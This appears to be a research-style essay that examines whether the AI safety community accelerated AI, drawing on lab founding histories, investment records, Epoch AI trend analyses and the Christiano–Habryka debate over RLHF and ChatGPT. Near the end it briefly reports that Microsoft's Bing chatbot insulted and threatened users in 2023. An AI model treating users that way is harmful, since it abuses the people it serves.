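To estimate the effect of the safety-motivated labs as a group, we need the lag to the first lab outside it. Since March 2023, every model that set a record in Epoch AI's reasoning and non-reasoning series has come from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The scores show how long other companies took to match some of those models:

| Record-setting model | Release | First model elsewhere with at least the same score | Lag |
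|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | 16.3 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | Grok 4 (xAI) | 6.7 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 6.4 months |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 5.3 months |

Elon Musk, who founded xAI, also helped found OpenAI. If we leave out xAI as well, the lag rises to 7.2 months for o1 and 8 months for GPT-5. GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points, so the 16-month figure is rough.

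These lags have become shorter, which could mean that outsiders are better able to do the work themselves or that they have more to copy. All the outsiders could read about the leaders' models and use them before building their own. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* argues that the gap widens and narrows in cycles, as a leading lab jumps ahead with a new approach and others then work out what it did and catch up. The average gap over a whole cycle would underestimate how far ahead the leader was at the start.

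On the other hand, the table removes too much. Google formed Google DeepMind in 2023 by merging DeepMind with its own AI group, Google Brain. Without DeepMind, Google Brain would still have had the transformer, specialised chips and plenty of money. Many of the researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic might also have worked there or at Meta, so d could be large too.

### Old ideas and new bets

Machine learning has some clear cases of several people making the same discovery independently. Backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, works backwards from an error to calculate how each connection should change. The Finnish mathematician Seppo Linnainmaa published the underlying calculation in 1970, and Paul Werbos discussed its use for adjusting models in his 1974 doctoral thesis. In 1985 and 1986, David Parker, Yann LeCun, and a group of David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald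 Williams all described versions for neural networks. If any one of them had not done this work, the method would probably have been delayed by a year or two at most.

It still took until 2012 for a network trained this way to win the image-recognition contest that convinced much of the field. The network needed more than a million labelled photographs and fast graphics chips, neither of which researchers had in 1986, and for most of those 26 years nobody could have made the bet successfully.

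The history of scaling laws is different because the means to discover them were available much sooner. In December 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu showed that errors in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition fall predictably as training data grows. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published similar laws for language models, finding that each tenfold increase in computing power reduced prediction error by about 11% with the best choice of model size. The two discoveries were not independent, since the OpenAI paper cited Baidu's and one of its authors, Dario Amodei, had worked on speech recognition at Baidu.

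By the end of 2017, anyone could read about both the transformer and the predictable benefits of scale. Nvidia's V100 chips, which OpenAI used to train GPT-3, had also gone on sale that year. Training GPT-3 took about 160 times as much computation as Epoch AI estimates for GPT-2. Lambda, a cloud computing company, estimated that the training would cost about $4.6 million at its prices. Google had paid almost ten times as much to recruit Hinton and two students, so it could have afforded the experiment.

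This suggests that more labs had the idea than were willing to bet on it. Still, the final training run was only part of the cost, and in 2017 nobody knew whether a lower prediction error would make a model useful. OpenAI reduced that uncertainty with GPT-2 in 2019 before building GPT-3. GPT-3 came about two and a half years after Baidu's paper, a much shorter gap than the twenty years Wentworth cites for Shannon's information theory. The gap is evidence that OpenAI moved sooner than others, but it does not show that everyone else would have held back for long.

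### Computing power and the largest innovations

To estimate how much a research community mattered, it helps to know how much progress came from a few ideas, which someone else might have had, and how much came from larger computers, which someone else might have paid for. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 to separate the two. It found that better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. But when it used Shapley values to divide the credit, it attributed 60–95% of the improvement to more computing and the rest to better methods.

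Earlier estimates implied that better methods had made AI training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and co-authors, examined which methods could account for that gain. Gundlach's team removed individual innovations from small models and measured how much more computing the models then needed. Those innovations explained less than a tenfold gain, and others from the published literature explained less than another tenfold, for a combined gain of less than 100-fold.

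Most of the missing gain came from methods that help more as models grow. Transformers had a modest advantage over the older LSTM design in small models but a much larger one in large models. After allowing for this, the team could explain a 6,930-fold gain. At the largest scale, 91% of it came from the move to transformers and DeepMind's 2022 finding, from its Chinchilla project, that labs should train smaller models on more data.

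Google researchers outside DeepMind invented the transformer, so the largest innovation did not come from a safety-motivated lab. Credit for DeepMind's Chinchilla is harder to assign because it corrected OpenAI's 2020 advice to spend most additional computing on larger models. Labs might have followed that advice for longer without DeepMind, but they might not have made the mistake at all if OpenAI had not existed. A list of who produced each gain leaves out these connections.

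These studies also make it harder to separate ideas from money, since a method that helps only at great scale is of little use until somebody builds a large model. They cover the initial training of language models only up to 2023, so they leave out reasoning models. *Keeping up with the GPTs* credits OpenAI and Google with modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, and notes that both had unusually large amounts of computing power. (Baidu has a good claim to part of the credit for scaling laws.) It concludes that computing power is the biggest factor in determining which companies can compete at the frontier. If so, a lab may have affected timing most by persuading investors to pay for more chips, which a count of its inventions would leave out.

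### Breaks in the trend

A lab or an idea that greatly sped up AI might leave a visible bend in measured progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* looked for one in scores from late 2021 to late 2025. It fitted two connected straight lines to the scores, trying thousands of dates for the change in slope. The best fit had the change on 8 April 2024, when progress rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90% range for the date was March 2023 to August 2024.

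The whole range falls before OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, although people often attribute the change to reasoning models. The method may partly explain this, because fitting two lines that have to meet would tend to place the bend before September if scores jumped suddenly that month. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore tried separate lines for reasoning and other models, as well as several kinds of smooth curve. Separate lines predicted later results best on three of four measures, and they showed both a jump and progress two to three times as fast among reasoning models. Several accelerating curves also did well, so there may have been no single break. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* likewise warns that real accelerations might be gradual.

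Even a sharp break could have several causes. Within a few months, labs began to use more reinforcement learning, let models think longer and trained them to write out their reasoning. They were also spending much more on computers than before ChatGPT. The three measures that sped up are weighted towards programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers. The fourth, which allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of earlier data.

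Suppose, however, that reasoning models caused the whole change and that OpenAI started it. Without OpenAI, another lab would have started the faster trend L months later, while progress continued at the old rate in the meantime. Later milestones would then arrive late by

delay = L × (1 − old rate / new rate)

With Epoch AI's latest rates of 6 and 14 points a year and DeepSeek's lag of 4.3 months, the delay is 4.3 × (1 − 6/14), or about 2.5 months. If DeepSeek would have needed a year longer without OpenAI's example, the lag rises to 16.3 months and the delay to 9.3. The bend in the trend would look much the same in both cases, so we can't use its size to determine which delay is right.

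## Did concern about AI risk cause DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to exist?

To judge whether OpenAI would have existed without the AI safety community, we can use letters, court exhibits, investment records and founders' own accounts to check the founding stories step by step, as historians did with Szilard. We can't answer the question from trends in AI progress.

Three claims are easy to confuse: that the community caused the labs to exist, that it only influenced whom they hired, and that it only gave ambitious people an attractive way to describe what they wanted to do anyway.

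### Altman's remark about Yudkowsky

Altman made the first claim in 2023, when he wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took the subject seriously, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He added that Yudkowsky might at some point deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, omits the qualification and writes that Altman thinks Yudkowsky deserves a Nobel Prize.

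Altman took no part in DeepMind's first funding round, so his claim about it is secondhand. He did help decide to start OpenAI, and few people are better placed to know the reasons. But he was writing more than seven years later and teasing a critic who thought his company was endangering the world. A letter from 2015 is better evidence of what he thought then, although people also write letters to please their readers.

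### DeepMind

Of DeepMind's founders, Shane Legg had the closest ties to people who worried about AI. He told TIME that more than two decades ago, after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by Ray Kurzweil, a futurist who looked forward to human-level AI, he first estimated a 50% chance that it would arrive by 2028. In 2003 he began a doctorate on the subject. His thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian branch of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). By then he had been working towards AGI for years, so the prize may have encouraged him but was not why he took up the work.

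Legg's concern about the risks was real. Shortly before co-founding DeepMind, he proposed an organisation that would back several AGI teams and develop ideas about safety in the background until one of the teams began to succeed. In a 2011 interview he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". He had little to gain commercially from saying this, since most researchers thought such talk was absurd. But he doubted that anyone could make AGI safe before knowing how it would work, so his concern gave him no reason to delay working on it.

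Demis Hassabis had wanted to build AI since his teens, his biographer Sebastian Mallaby said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*. Mallaby's book describes Hassabis as "never part of the Singularity crowd", as quoted in *Book review*, a discussion of the book on LessWrong.

That crowd still led him to his first major investor, Peter Thiel. In 2010 the founders attended the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute organised with Thiel's support. According to Millicosm's *Book Review*, which draws on Mallaby, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. Metz and colleagues also credit Yudkowsky with the introduction, but they begin their account at a party in Thiel's San Francisco house. Mallaby says that Hassabis caught Thiel's interest at the conference by talking about bishops and knights in chess, and made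 his real pitch at the house the next day. The evidence for the introduction is therefore what people remembered years later.

The investment itself is much better documented. Thiel's fund put in £1.4 million, and Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders* gives the holdings that DeepMind reported to the British company register around the time of its sale to Google in January 2014. As percentages of all shares, they were:

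| Shareholder | Share of DeepMind |
|---|---|
| Founders Fund (Thiel) | 27.4% |
| Demis Hassabis | 20.9% |
| Mustafa Suleyman | 5.3% |
| Shane Legg | 4.5% |
| Elon Musk | 3.1% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 0.1% |

Thiel's fund owned more of DeepMind than any one founder, but less than the three together. Jaan Tallinn, whose early investment critics often mention, joined only in later rounds and says he ended up with about 1%, so his money can't have got DeepMind started.

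It is harder to know whether Hassabis would have found another backer. He recalled that raising the first money was "very hard" (Tremendous, *Why Almost Every Investor Passed on DeepMind*, 2026), and the company had no product or revenue. Digitopoly's *Book Review* (2026) mentions only a few wealthy individuals in London who might have invested. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that there was "no plan B". These accounts depend largely on Hassabis, and founders often like to emphasize how close they came to failure.

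Hassabis also said he spent a year preparing to meet Thiel. If so, he had already chosen Thiel and might have reached him without Yudkowsky. Thiel was probably much harder to replace than Yudkowsky's introduction. He does not seem to have invested to make AI safer, since *Book review* says he liked DeepMind partly because it was such an unfashionable bet. By late 2012 he had stopped investing because he thought DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. The community's main contribution was to bring together the few people with money who took AGI seriously.

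Two years after Thiel's investment, money was much easier to find. Hinton's success with image recognition set off the bidding for his team, and by the end of 2012 Google and Facebook both wanted to buy DeepMind. None of this depended on the AI safety community. If Thiel had said no, the founders might have raised money a few years later or taken jobs at Google Brain, which started in 2011. Google Brain was the nearest substitute for DeepMind as a large neural-network laboratory, but it focused less on learning by trial and error. Facebook had a team working on the game of Go in 2015, but its program was far weaker than AlphaGo, the DeepMind system that beat one of the world's best players in 2016.

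Concern about risk may have had more effect on who bought DeepMind. Metz and colleagues report that the founders demanded a ban on military use and an independent board to oversee any AGI, and that Facebook offered more money than Google but refused these conditions. Mallaby gives a different reason for turning Facebook down. Hassabis tested Mark Zuckerberg by mentioning 3D printing and augmented reality, and found him as excited about them as about AI. Google could also provide a lot of computing power, so it might have bought DeepMind even if the founders had never mentioned safety.

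### OpenAI

OpenAI's founding is the best documented of the three, because Musk's lawsuit made many of the founders' emails public. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed something like a Manhattan Project, in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and researchers would earn what they might at a successful start-up. In June he sent a fuller plan that made safety a "first-class requirement", and Musk agreed to all of it.

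In February 2015, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he recommended *Superintelligence*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. In a second post he thanked the people who had read his drafts, including Dario Amodei, Holden Karnofsky of the funder Open Philanthropy, and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI. These posts are nearly conclusive evidence that the community was influencing Altman three months before he wrote to Musk. They are weaker support for what he later said about Yudkowsky, who had co-founded MIRI and influenced Bostrom but was not among the people Altman thanked.

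Musk's fear of AI also predated OpenAI. Hassabis says he first alarmed Musk around 2012, over lunch at SpaceX, by pointing out that a superintelligent machine could follow people to Mars. Musk then invested in DeepMind. In August 2014, he recommended Bostrom's book and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

Rivalry is just as well documented. Musk tried to buy DeepMind in 2014, but Hassabis turned him down because Musk lacked the computers. In February 2016 Musk emailed colleagues that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". In late 2017 he tried to take control of OpenAI and combine it with Tesla. These actions are hard to explain if he only wanted to prevent extinction. But if he only wanted to win, he had little reason to put $38 million into a nonprofit he could not own (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The two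 motives also overlapped, because the founders' greatest fear was that Hassabis and Google would control AGI.

Later stories about the founding are less reliable. Musk testified in 2026 that he once asked Larry Page, Google's co-founder, what would happen if AI wiped out humanity, and that Page said it would be fine as long as AI survived (Invezz, *Verdict delivered, cracks exposed*, 2026). Such conversations helped persuade Musk to start OpenAI. Metz and colleagues describe a quarrel of this kind at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, while Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson dates it to 2013. If it happened in July 2015, it cannot have prompted Altman's email in May, though it may have made Musk more determined.

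The email also shows that Altman and Musk had been discussing a rival laboratory for almost three months when DeepMind's ethics board met at Musk's rocket company in August 2015. This weakens a story told by Hassabis's side. Mallaby writes that Hassabis was angry because Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman had listened to DeepMind's plans at that meeting and then used them to double-cross him. They may still have learned something useful there.

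The trial did not settle any of this. In May 2026 a jury decided after two hours that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its advisory verdict. The jury did not rule on the merits (Goldman 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). It therefore left open whether Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder, had abandoned OpenAI's original mission (Michigan Public 2026). Both sides also had reasons to describe the founding in ways that helped their case. Musk needed to show that others had betrayed a charitable mission, and OpenAI argued that he had once supported a for-profit company. The 2015 emails deserve more weight because they were not written to persuade a jury.

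Open Philanthropy's grant came too late to explain why OpenAI exists. In March 2017, more than a year after OpenAI launched, Open Philanthropy promised it $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. The grant was a little under a quarter of the roughly $130 million that OpenAI says it received in donations as a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy said it expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI rather than from the money, so the grant is evidence that it was trying to influence the lab.

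If OpenAI had not existed, Google, Facebook and universities would probably have hired most of its first researchers, and could have done much of the same early research on robots and games. It is less clear who would have done its work on large language models.

### Who scaled GPT-2 and GPT-3

Some critics say that people who feared AI did the work that made it dangerous. henryaj argues that the early discovery of scaling laws made it much less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, though he admits that it might all have happened anyway. Others in the AI safety community go further, arguing that Amodei and his colleagues removed most of the obstacles to a product like ChatGPT and should have refused to build anything larger than OpenAI's first GPT.

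The journalist Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) gives the most detailed account of this period. Amodei's safety researchers had been training simple simulated agents with human feedback and wanted a language model good enough to discuss human values. Amodei told Hao this in 2019, before anyone knew what GPT-3 would lead to, so it is fairly good evidence that concern about safety was one reason for scaling GPT-2. He then argued that OpenAI should scale its models as fast as possible to extend its lead, but not release them immediately.

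For GPT-3, Amodei wanted to use all 10,000 chips in a supercomputer that Microsoft was building for OpenAI. Until then, people had considered a few dozen chips a lot. Many colleagues doubted the plan would work, and some preferred to scale up gradually. But Ilya Sutskever, Brockman and Altman supported him. Sutskever wanted to test his own belief in scaling, while Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile.

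The lists of authors on the papers show how the work was divided:

| Paper | Authors | Later founders of Anthropic among them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (2018) | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-2 (2019) | 6 | 1 |
| Scaling laws (January 2020) | 10 | 4 |
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | 31 | 6 |

Alec Radford was the first author of the GPT and GPT-2 papers, and Sutskever was an author of both, but neither joined Anthropic. The GPT-3 paper's statement of contributions names Amodei as the leader of the research and credits Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, two more of Anthropic's founders, with predicting that a giant model would bring further gains. But it also calls Sutskever an early advocate of scaling such models and credits Radford with first showing that language models could learn a task from a few examples.

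Anthropic's founders led the work on GPT-3, as the critics say, but the idea of scaling language models did not depend on them. Without them, Sutskever and Radford would probably have continued to build larger models, though perhaps in smaller steps. The two groups are also not entirely distinct, since Sutskever later led an OpenAI team that worked on controlling superintelligence.

Scaling up GPT-2 may also have helped fund GPT-3. Hao reports that Bill Gates was the last important sceptic at Microsoft about investing in OpenAI, and that a demonstration of an enlarged GPT-2 in April 2019 persuaded him just enough. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year. But Microsoft's chief executive and other senior managers already supported the deal, so they might have found a way to proceed without Gates.

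Companies outside the AI safety community were building larger language models too. Nvidia described one with 8.3 billion parameters in August 2019, and Microsoft one with 17 billion in February 2020, three months before GPT-3. Both came after GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion, so GPT-2 may have influenced them. GPT-3 was ten times the size of Microsoft's model, but Microsoft might have reached GPT-3's size in several steps. It had the money, the chips and a working team, which makes it at least as good a substitute for OpenAI as Google is.

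Hao thinks nobody else would have made the same bet. She reports that after GPT-3, Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, wanted to pool its computing power to train one giant model, but that Google's leaders did not adopt the idea until ChatGPT frightened them. This overstates the delay, because Google announced PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, in April 2022, almost eight months before ChatGPT. Hao also reports that managers at Facebook refused to give researchers similar resources, so Facebook was less likely than Google to have made the bet.

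A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised $1 billion without saying exactly what the product would be. Huawei described a model with up to 200 billion parameters in April 2021, so Chinese companies could build at this scale before ChatGPT. But that was 11 months after GPT-3, so it is only evidence that a Chinese company was willing to build such a model after OpenAI had.

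### Anthropic

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020. Metz and colleagues, citing five people familiar with the matter, report that he thought the Microsoft deal was making OpenAI too commercial, and that his group tried to get the board to remove Altman before leaving the company. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei denied that they had left over Microsoft or commercialisation, and pointed out that he had helped to commercialise GPT-3. He said he wanted to pursue his own vision of how to develop AI responsibly, with people he trusted.

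Hao's sources mention both distrust of Altman and a wish for control. One of those who left told her that the group was "on a clock", because scaling laws implied that training a leading model would keep getting more expensive. This suggests that Anthropic's founders meant to compete from the start. Safety could still have been a motive, since they thought research on safe AI required leading models. But nobody has published emails from the departure comparable to those from OpenAI's founding, so the evidence for the founders' reasons comes mostly from recollection and anonymous sources.

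The early investments are much clearer. Tallinn led Anthropic's first round of $124 million in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, the main funder of Open Philanthropy, also invested. Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led a second round of $580 million in April 2022. His companies provided about $500 million of that, which was about 70% of the $704 million raised in both rounds.

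Bankman-Fried's money had long been connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and overlaps with the AI safety community. *Empire of AI* describes a 2013 paper in which William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, argued that getting rich to give the money away could do more good than working for a charity. MacAskill had personally encouraged Bankman-Fried, then a student, to do this. Without the movement, Bankman-Fried might never have made his fortune or developed the interest in AI safety that led him to invest.

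Other investors might have paid for a smaller Anthropic. Cohere, a Canadian language-model company co-founded by a former Google researcher, raised $40 million in 2021 and $125 million in early 2022, mostly from conventional investors. The team that had just built GPT-3 could probably have raised at least as much. But Cohere's $165 million total is less than a quarter of what Anthropic received, so Anthropic would have had to train smaller models or give investors more control. Amazon and Google invested billions in Anthropic in 2023, after ChatGPT made the business case obvious.

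Anthropic's existence depended more on the community's people and money than DeepMind's or OpenAI's did. The nearest substitute for Anthropic was OpenAI, where its founders, a group of experienced researchers, already worked. If they had stayed, OpenAI would have been stronger, and the world would have had one fewer leading lab.

The labs also depended on one another. Musk and Altman started OpenAI largely because Google owned DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders met and learned to build large models at OpenAI. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose there is a 40% chance that DeepMind would have failed without Yudkowsky's introduction, a 60% chance that nobody would have founded OpenAI if DeepMind had failed, and a 90% chance that there would have been no Anthropic without OpenAI. The chance that the introduction was necessary for OpenAI through this chain is then 0.4 × 0.6 = 24%, and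 for Anthropic about 22%. The community also influenced OpenAI and Anthropic in other ways, so removing all of it would have had a larger effect than removing one introduction.

### Hiring and language

There is good evidence that concern about AI risk influenced whom the labs hired. Legg told TIME that he used to talk to job applicants about how soon AGI might arrive and how dangerous it could be, to see how they reacted. But he was looking for people comfortable thinking far beyond current technology, not necessarily people who were worried. By 2023 about a quarter of DeepMind's employees belonged to an internal group for those interested in AGI, and many of them may have been more excited than afraid.

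OpenAI's mission helped it recruit people whom a new nonprofit could hardly have attracted with salary alone. Google tried hard to keep Sutskever. He earned more than $1.9 million at OpenAI in 2016, according to its tax return, but he later told The New York Times that he had turned down offers several times as large. Part of the attraction was probably the promise of openness and independence from Google. For Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both joined within about a year of the launch, work on safety was clearly a large part of the attraction.

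The claim that the community supplied only language is harder to test, because a sincere founder and a cynical one might use the same words. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that every early AI lab began with people saying they must not destroy humanity. He also noticed that the founders liked to compare themselves to the makers of the atomic bomb. Altman told him he shared a birthday with Robert Oppenheimer, and Hassabis said his first office was near the crossing where Szilard thought of the chain reaction. Such comparisons can express fear, but they also make the speaker sound important.

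The founders' financial sacrifices are better evidence that their concern was sincere than their statements are. Hassabis and his colleagues accepted a smaller payout than Facebook offered, Musk donated tens of millions of dollars, and Sutskever took less money than he could have earned elsewhere. Each may have had other reasons, but these choices would be surprising if concern about the technology had been only a sales pitch. Google Brain hired many of the best researchers in the field without any founding statement about human extinction. But it had Google's money and computers from the start, while DeepMind and OpenAI had to persuade people to join before they had much to offer beyond their stated aims.

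## How many months or years: estimates of the effect on AI timelines

Even if the AI safety community helped create all three labs, it may have made little difference to when advanced AI arrives. An AI timeline is the expected time until AI reaches a stated level of capability, such as matching humans at most cognitive work. Several people have estimated how much the community shortened AI timelines, mostly in online discussions in 2023. The two who explained their reasoning in most detail were Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, and Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, the organisation behind the online forum LessWrong.

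| Who made the estimate | What they imagined removing | How much sooner advanced AI arrives because of it |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | His own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano, 2023 | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka, 2023 | The release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |
| A critic of Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic | 3–5 months |
| A former AI hobbyist, 2023 | The community's influence | Less than 4 years |
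| An angry LessWrong commenter, 2023 | The community's influence | About 5 years |
| Habryka, 2023 | The community's influence | 3% chance of more than 10 years |

These estimates are all personal judgements, not calculations from a statistical comparison. They can't be added together, because removing the whole community would also remove much of what the other rows describe.

### The release of ChatGPT

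In January 2023, about two months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Christiano published a defence of his work on RLHF. In a footnote he added later, he guessed that he had been among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI between 2017 and 2020, but not among the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years. That is consistent with his estimate of a few days' acceleration, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

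Habryka thought this greatly understated the effect of RLHF. In his view, RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and he attributed most of that effect to RLHF.

Christiano at first found the $10 billion figure unreasonable, but he had not realised how broadly Habryka was defining investment. Habryka put the total for 2023 at $200–500 billion, with about $100 billion going to new companies and the rest spent inside companies such as Google and Microsoft. An extra $10 billion would be 2–5% of that, which Christiano was willing to accept. They still disagreed about how much time the extra money would save.

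A simple way to rebuild the calculation is to assume that progress is proportional to investment and that the extra money lasts for one year:

weeks saved = 52 × (extra investment / total investment) × multiplier

The multiplier is how much more an extra dollar advances AI than an average dollar does. Habryka used 3–5 because he expected much of the new money to go directly towards AGI. Christiano did not use a multiplier.

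| Step | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment as a share of the total | 2–5% | 2–5% |
| Weeks saved if every dollar counts equally | 1–2.6 | 1–2.6 |
| Multiplier | none | 3–5 |
| Weeks saved after the multiplier | 1–2.6 | 3–13 |
| Estimate each gave for the release | 1–4 | 8–16 |

The multiplier therefore explains most of the gap. With $350 billion of total investment and a multiplier of 4, the formula gives about 6 weeks, while the middle of Habryka's range is 12 weeks. The rest of the gap comes from his belief that the increase in investment would last, and from a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

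Habryka based the multiplier on an earlier guess that a dollar spent on applying AI speeds up AGI only a tenth as much as a dollar spent on AGI research. If 10% of ordinary AI investment goes to AGI research, an average dollar is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 of an AGI research dollar. For the new money to be worth four times as much per dollar, 73% of it would have to go to AGI research. A multiplier of 5 would require 94%. These shares are possible if most of the money went to OpenAI and its closest rivals, but not if it was spread across thousands of start-ups building products on other companies' models.

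Another commenter thought Habryka's total was too high, because $50 billion each would let four large technology companies hire about 55,000 people apiece, assuming $300,000 in salary and $600,000 in equipment per person. The commenter thought $50 billion for all the major companies together was more likely. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for new companies would bring the total to $150 billion, and an extra $10 billion would then save about 3.5 weeks even without a multiplier. But the $10 billion is also harder to believe if the whole industry was smaller.

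### Why large effects can add up to more than the total

Christiano also objected that Habryka's way of assigning credit would explain far more than 100% of the variation in AI investment. If ChatGPT was worth $10 billion, GPT-3, the founding of OpenAI, good graphics chips, Google's decisions and many other causes would also need a share of the credit.

He later pointed out a flaw in this objection. The variances of independent causes add up to the total variance, so the sizes of their effects can add up to much more than the typical variation. Suppose investment typically differs from its expected level by $100 billion. Its variance, in billions of dollars squared, is 100² = 10,000. A cause that raises or lowers investment by $10 billion contributes 10² = 100, so it would take 100 such causes to produce the total variance. If they all raised investment, they would add $1 trillion, but some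 raise it while others lower it, so their effects mostly cancel out.

Habryka had guessed that investment varied by about 50% from year to year, or $100–250 billion. A $10 billion effect would account for at most 1% of the variance. An effect that small is possible, but this isn't evidence that ChatGPT had one. The causes are also not independent, since ChatGPT depended on GPT-3, which would not have existed without OpenAI.

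### How long the excitement would have waited

Christiano thought it would be better to ask how many dollars of investment ChatGPT brought forward, and by how long. Before ChatGPT, people had not noticed how good language models had become, but he expected that they would have found out without it no later than the release of GPT-4, which came out three and a half months after ChatGPT.

We can estimate the effect of such a wait with the same formula as for reasoning models. On Epoch AI's index, progress rose from 8.3 points a year to 15.5 in 2024. If the investment boom caused the whole increase and would otherwise have started three and a half months later, the delay would be

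3.5 × (1 − 8.3/15.5) ≈ 1.6 months

or about 7 weeks, just below Habryka's range. If the boom caused only a quarter of the increase, progress without it would have been 13.7 points a year, and the delay falls to less than 2 weeks, which is within Christiano's range. Their disagreement therefore depends mainly on how much of the later progress came from the boom. The delay would also be longer if GPT-4, without a popular chatbot, had failed to cause the same excitement.

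### Would somebody else have built RLHF?

Christiano said others were certain to use RLHF eventually. He wanted it to exist early so researchers could study its failures and move on to harder problems, such as how to judge an answer no human can check. His team worked on it before it mattered commercially, and he expected that without them, others would have done so once it did.

Habryka had heard safety researchers argue both that RLHF would make little difference to companies and that nobody else was likely to do the work. He thought the success of ChatGPT had refuted the first claim, and that the second meant the researchers were responsible. Separating the date of RLHF from the date of advanced AI makes the two claims easier to reconcile. OpenAI first used RLHF on a language model in 2019. If this would otherwise have happened in 2022, the researchers brought the method forward by three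 years but hardly affected when companies could sell a good chatbot.

It is less clear whether other companies would have been ready by 2022. Habryka pointed out that among other labs focused on making AI more capable, only Anthropic had set up its own RLHF system, and it employed many of the same people. DeepMind is a partial counterexample, because in September 2022 it described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. But Geoffrey Irving, who had led OpenAI's first RLHF work on language models, had since moved to DeepMind and helped build Sparrow, so Sparrow is poor evidence that people outside the original group would have developed the method.

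Christiano's own candidate was John Schulman, whose team at OpenAI built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3, so Christiano thought he would have used RLHF or something just as good. Habryka replied that Schulman was also motivated by safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would help commercialise AI. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

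Even if nobody else had developed RLHF, companies might have managed without it. OpenAI sold a version of GPT-3.5 trained on good examples that people had written or chosen, and later a version trained with RLHF. Christiano considered the difference between them real but modest. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use, had been trained for conversation and gave the public its first look at two years of progress. However, one commenter had found the earlier version unimpressive in several small Turing tests, and noticed on the day ChatGPT came out that it was much better at conversation.

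### The Bing chatbot

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and it soon insulted and threatened users. The essayist Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it on sample conversations without using RLHF. Habryka argued that, if so, Bing showed that the next best method after RLHF produced a chatbot too unpleasant to be a viable product.

Commenters pointed out several other differences between Bing and ChatGPT. Bing could search the web, so users could publish text about the chatbot for it to find and react to. It also repeated itself a lot, while Google's LaMDA and the earlier version of GPT-3.5 did not, even though neither had used RLHF. This suggests that Microsoft's training was poor even by the standards of the simpler method. Microsoft later confirmed that Bing ran on an early version of GPT-4, so the underlying model was different too.

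Bing is still useful evidence that companies care about more than average quality. One commenter suggested that RLHF might do little to improve good answers but a lot to prevent bad ones, and a famous company may refuse to release a chatbot that embarrasses it once in a thousand conversations. But the claim about how Microsoft trained Bing was a guess, so the case can't show how long companies would have taken to solve the problem without RLHF.

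In May 2023, researchers at Meta ran a cleaner test by training a model called LIMA on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without RLHF. Human judges found its answers at least as good as those of OpenAI's RLHF version of GPT-3.5 in 65% of comparisons. This supports Christiano's view that good examples could have produced a useful assistant. It is weaker evidence about how well such an assistant would have handled millions of users, some of them trying to make it misbehave.

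Christiano thought there was a better case against safety-motivated people in his community helping to train large language models, and he believed this had mattered more than RLHF. He also conceded that most follow-up work to RLHF needed larger models than he had expected, about 100 times larger for one line of research. His team could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and worked on other things in the meantime.

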